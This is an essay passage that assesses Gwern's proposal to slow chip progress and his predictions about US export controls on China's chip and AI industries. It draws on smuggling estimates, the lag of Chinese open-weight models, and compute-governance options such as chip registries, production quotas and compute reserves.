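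China sometimes gave way. In November 2022, for example, its commerce ministry let American officials inspect Chinese companies to check how they used American technology, after refusing such inspections since the first Trump administration. Chip companies and local governments had petitioned for the change to avoid being blacklisted. Gwern had expected business interests to resist an agreement, but these companies pressed their government to cooperate.

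### Smuggling

See was right about smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. One of the larger criminal cases, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved about $160 million worth of chips that the defendants had exported or tried to export. American officials had reason to expect smuggling. In 2015 the government stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but according to CSIS the university later built new supercomputers with the banned chips.

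Gwern argued that nobody could hide a competitive fab, which still seems correct, but finished chips are much easier to move. In 2012 he called chips "small & hugely fungible", though only to argue that a country with a fab would keep little of the profit. Chipmaking tools are harder to smuggle because they are large and need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer, so controls on tools are easier to enforce than controls on chips.

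### Gwern's predictions in 2022

A week after the October rules, Gwern wrote that they sounded like "the collapse of Chinese semiconductors". He expected bankruptcies to spread from one company to the next until the engineers had scattered, so that China would later have to start almost from scratch. He was reacting to reports that ASML had withdrawn its support staff and that American employees had stopped work overnight, and he asked whether something was missing from the reports. Later news coverage described the limits on Americans as narrower than people had feared.

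In November, Gwern wrote that the embargo had held for its first five or six weeks and had done serious damage. Biren, a designer of AI chips, had laid off a third of its staff. Apple had considered buying up to 40% of its iPhone storage chips from the Chinese company YMTC, but had frozen the plan. Gwern now thought it unclear whether there would be a collapse, but warned that it was too early to rule one out, because companies can survive for a long time on cash and stockpiles before they suddenly fail.

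China's chip industry has not collapsed after four years of controls, which is long enough to judge. The research company TrendForce had predicted that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced storage chips by 2024, but in early 2025 TechInsights found YMTC chips with more than 200 layers, well above the 2022 rule's threshold of 128. Biren went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Gwern was most surprised that China had announced no large bailout. To explain this, he suggested that President Xi Jinping distrusted software companies and had only seen harm from shortages of ordinary chips, so Xi might rationally decide to accept the loss. About three weeks later, on 13 December, Reuters reported that China was preparing a package of more than $143 billion for its chip companies. Gwern added a correction to his comment, and wrote that an industry that couldn't survive with that much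 money didn't deserve to. However, the $143 billion was a plan described by unnamed sources, and the fund that China set up in 2024 was a third of that size.

In the same discussion, Gwern argued that a government that wanted to lead the world had to pay whatever advanced chips cost, as the United States had paid for the atomic bomb. Another participant replied that America and its allies could outspend China, and gave China less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading fab by 2032 and less than a 5% chance by 2042, whatever it did.

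Gwern also called embargoes "one-shot weapons" that work very well at first but become less effective as the target finds alternatives. His examples were China's attempt to withhold rare earth metals and Russia's to withhold gas. His claim has held up better for chips than for chipmaking tools. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American rules had caused much of that, but by then the Chinese government was also discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so a threat to withhold them had become somewhat less effective. China still had no replacement for an EUV machine three years after the rules.

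### Lost years or faster self-sufficiency

When news of the chip restrictions came out in September 2022, critics warned that the restrictions would help China in the long run. Chinese designers had too few customers to compete with Nvidia, and they could not win more until they could compete. Customers also found it hard to leave CUDA, the Nvidia software that makes its chips easier to program. The critics argued that a ban would change this by sending Nvidia's customers to Chinese companies. CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought the October rules addressed the problem. Chinese companies might win the orders, but they could not make competitive chips without foreign fabs or advanced tools.

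So far both sides have been partly right. Huawei gained a protected market that it would probably not have won against Nvidia. Its low yields and its reliance on chips from TSMC suggest that manufacturing held it back, as CSIS expected. It is harder to determine how much of China's progress the controls caused, because the government was subsidising chip companies heavily long before 2022, as Gwern's essay noted. But even the higher estimate for 2025 put Huawei at about 300,000 of its leading chip, while Nvidia sold millions.

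## Whether limiting chips slows AI, and what compute governance proposes

Gwern expected fast chips to favour brain emulation, and mathematical insight to favour de novo AGI. But the AI that people went on to build from algorithms needed vast numbers of chips. Today's systems are artificial neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of these networks to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train them on chips designed for computer graphics. Their performance has since improved fairly predictably as developers have used more computing power.

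Chips therefore matter to AI even more than Gwern thought, but his plan to delay one kind of AI and spare the other no longer works. A government that had slowed chip development from 2012 to hold back emulation would have held back neural networks too. A LessWrong reader had warned that the plan would more likely stop both kinds of AI than change their order, and this now looks right. Another reader doubted that the order needed changing, and expected emulation to arrive too late to matter because companies already used engineered AI while nobody could emulate even a flatworm. So far, engineered AI has stayed ahead of emulation without anyone deliberately slowing Moore's law.

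### Chips and algorithms

Gwern was right that insight would matter. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 6,000 chips one year needs about 1,000 the next.

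Scarce chips still hold developers back by slowing the search for algorithms that would make up for the shortage, though it is hard to say by how much. Sastry and colleagues note that computing power lets researchers try more designs, and that some insights may appear only at large scale. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Efficiency gains also limit what any restriction can achieve. Sastry and colleagues expect the computation needed for a given capability to keep falling, and that needed for the best model of the day to keep rising. Limiting chips can therefore keep a country or company away from the frontier for as long as the limit holds, but it can only delay the spread of any particular capability, which is useful if people use the time to prepare.

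### How far behind Chinese models are

China offers the closest thing to a test, since American controls have restricted its access to chips for four years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well on the same index and the day the open model's weights were released.

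| Model | Developer | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 93 days. That lag included the 29 days since the model's release. Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser.

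How the gap is changing is less certain than its current size. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3 had cut the lag of the best open models from more than a year to about four months. But by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks is a mistake.

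Three months is a small gap for a country with so few advanced chips. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, three months of progress in algorithms is worth as much as having about 1.6 times as many chips. If Chinese developers' disadvantage in chips is larger than that, they must be making up the difference in other ways, such as renting chips abroad, inventing more efficient methods or learning from American models.

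The last of these usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. Moonshot replies that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of the company's own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This suggests that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but doesn't show how much it contributes.

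The lag is therefore a poor measure of the export controls' effect. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its model trailed by 177 days when Kimi's trailed by 93. American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out. Above all, nobody knows how large the lag would have been without the controls. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model a company can run, which test scores don't show.

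The November 2026 rule on renting chips in overseas data centres may provide better evidence. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. This ties progress directly to chips, although it is only a forecast. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) cites both the chip rules and tighter defences at OpenAI and Anthropic as causes of delays to GLM-5.5, a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes both pressures.

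The timing also makes it harder to blame the new rule for the slowdown, which began months before the rule took effect. 佘 observes that Chinese companies released small, fast models but no flagships from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October.

### Gwern's forecasts about Chinese AI

In October 2022, a week after the first controls, Gwern wrote that Chinese AI research would "stagnate at present Chinchilla-level runs". Chinchilla, a language model that Google's DeepMind had described earlier that year, had 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Gwern gave no end date, but the forecast has failed. DeepSeek's published figures for its December 2024 model, V3, imply about 3 × 10^24 training operations, more than five times as many as Chinchilla. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion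 parameters. That is 40 times as many as Chinchilla, though K3 uses only some of them at a time.

Gwern soon made a milder prediction. In November 2022 he wrote that Chinese researchers could still use their existing clusters, slowly build new ones from grey-market chips, and optimise small models. He expected their work to become less and less relevant and talented people to leave, while political leaders might not notice anything wrong. But the work has not become irrelevant. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

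Two years later, in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), Gwern made an "extreme bear case". He guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, but that they were scattered in lots of a dozen, a hundred or a thousand. Training a leading model takes a single, well-integrated cluster for three months or more, and smugglers carrying a few chips in their luggage cannot supply one. He thought China had more basic problems than a shortage of chips. Customers were reluctant to pay for AI, founders could lose their savings if a start-up failed, and researchers preferred copying Western successes to taking risks. He therefore expected China always to seem "just 6 months behind", even if the United States lifted its sanctions.

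He offered this for the sake of argument, as a counterweight to people who thought China was about to overtake the West. "I don't necessarily believe all this too strongly," he wrote, because China was far away and he knew no Mandarin. He also gave readers questions to ask themselves after 6, 12 and 18 months. Those dates have all passed.

For May 2025, he asked whether they were reading research papers in Mandarin or English, and where the latest result everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. The important papers were still in English, but one of the most widely imitated results of those months was DeepSeek-R1, from China. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The 130 days in Raschka's figures start on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview. DeepSeek was following an American company, as Gwern expected,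 but R1 was the kind of exciting model he thought China wasn't producing.

Gwern's question for November 2025 was whether the best AI data centre in the world was in mainland China, but the leading ones were American. His question for May 2026 was whether readers were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. No such model was available, even five months later. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model scored 55 in October on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models, which all scored 53.

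Gwern does well on these questions, but the last two are weak tests because China could have caught up with the United States without changing either answer. His suggestion that catching up might become harder as models grew was riskier. So far, each Chinese model in Raschka's figures has started out closer to the frontier than the one before, though Gwern was looking ahead to about 2028. His claim that lifting sanctions would change little remains untested, but Moonshot's expected delays suggest that tightening them makes a difference.

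### Governing AI through chips

Sastry and colleagues wrote the founding survey of compute governance. They recommend no particular policy, and the 19 authors disagree about which would be desirable. Their case for working through computing power rests on four properties:

- **Detectable:** Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable:** A government can keep someone from getting a physical chip much more easily than it can withhold data, algorithms or a trained model.
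- **Quantifiable:** People can measure, report and check computing power.
- **Concentrated:** A few companies control key steps in making AI chips.

Gwern relied mainly on the concentration of chipmaking, along with the difficulty of hiding a fab. His only lever was slowing the improvement of chips in general. Many of the survey's options would not slow that improvement. An international registry would record AI chips so that regulators knew who could train a large model. A compute cap could limit how many chips work together by letting each one exchange data at full speed with an approved group, but only slowly with chips outside it. Regulators could also require chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, or that begin a risky training run only after several parties approve it. The survey calls these built-in controls highly speculative and warns that attackers could misuse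 a remote off switch.

A production quota comes closest to Gwern's proposal. Governments would limit how many AI chips companies could make each year, which would slow the growth of AI worldwide. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to raise prices, discourage investment in fabs and provoke lasting opposition from chipmakers. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and chips not meant for AI, which make up the vast majority of chips. That would spare most of the embedded processors and everyday computers that Gwern feared his plan would make more expensive.

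Alternatively, governments could run a compute reserve, buying most or all leading AI chips at market prices and deciding how fast to release them. In one illustration, the reserve fills half of each order and keeps the other half for at least six months. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build fabs, whereas Gwern wanted to slow chip development itself. But the stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and whoever ran the reserve would have enormous power over the industry.

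Gwern's idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive also appears in the survey, under the name differential technological development. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Governments might, for example, subsidise computing power for people working on defences against cyberattacks. Gwern's plan failed because slowing all chips delays both kinds of technology when both need chips. Subsidies avoid this problem because a government can choose who gets the chips.

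None of this shows that Gwern influenced the field. The survey's reference list has no entry for Gwern or Branwen, and the survey describes a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as one of the first to highlight the importance of compute. It does cite the paper on the unilateralist's curse, an idea Gwern also used.

The survey describes the limits of compute governance. Each year, cheaper chips and better algorithms let more people build AI with a given capability, so a slower Moore's law makes AI easier to govern. Some powerful systems also need little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, some of the leading models of 2026 would have fallen below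 that threshold. A fixed threshold soon goes out of date because algorithms improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

Some researchers now propose treaties that would limit algorithms as well. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used in training and track AI chips to verify compliance. The agreement would also ban research that led towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could allow developers to build it within the cap. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because research can take place without a large factory or data centre.

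Sceptics of international control, such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer, doubt that rival powers would agree to it. Sastry and colleagues cite Thierer and share some of his concerns about concentrating so much power in one institution.

### The nuclear comparison

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern also used nuclear weapons to show how hard it is to sustain exponential progress. He compared bombs to processors, nuclear powers to countries with leading fabs, and explosive yield to processor speed, then imagined North Korea trying to expand its arsenal at the pace of Moore's law. Doubling the bombs' yield every 18 months would eventually require it to design weapons larger than any that the United States or Russia had built, while doubling their number instead would soon bankrupt it. A country shut out of the chip industry would face a similar task.

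But a country can build dangerous AI without sustaining Moore's law, just as North Korea built nuclear weapons without sustaining exponential progress. Sastry and colleagues expect developers who cannot buy the best chips to use larger numbers of worse ones, which costs more but can be enough.

The LessWrong reader "see" objected that a limit on chips, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would hurt every country that signed it. The reader added that many of the non-nuclear countries best able to build bombs had access to American ones through NATO. Gwern replied that advancing chip technology was even harder than building a bomb. This explains why a country that refused to sign would struggle on its own, but not why the main chipmaking countries would sign.

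Sastry and colleagues suggest a compute reserve in which membership would be the main or only way to obtain advanced chips. This might give some countries a reason to join, but the chipmaking countries already have access and would need another motive.

An appendix to the survey compares AI chips with uranium. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into fuel for reactors or bombs, much as fabs turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models. Governments control uranium largely by tracking it, with inspections, serial numbers and records of who has how much. They could track AI chips the same way, which would be less demanding than Gwern's plan because chips could keep improving. Chips would be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the international list for nuclear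 exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The authors also explain where the comparison fails. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they can uranium. Nuclear rules developed over decades, mostly in response to crises. A country with a bomb design still needs the material and practical skill to build one, whereas anyone who downloads a trained model can skip the computation used to train it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and later limits on chips cannot reverse that release.
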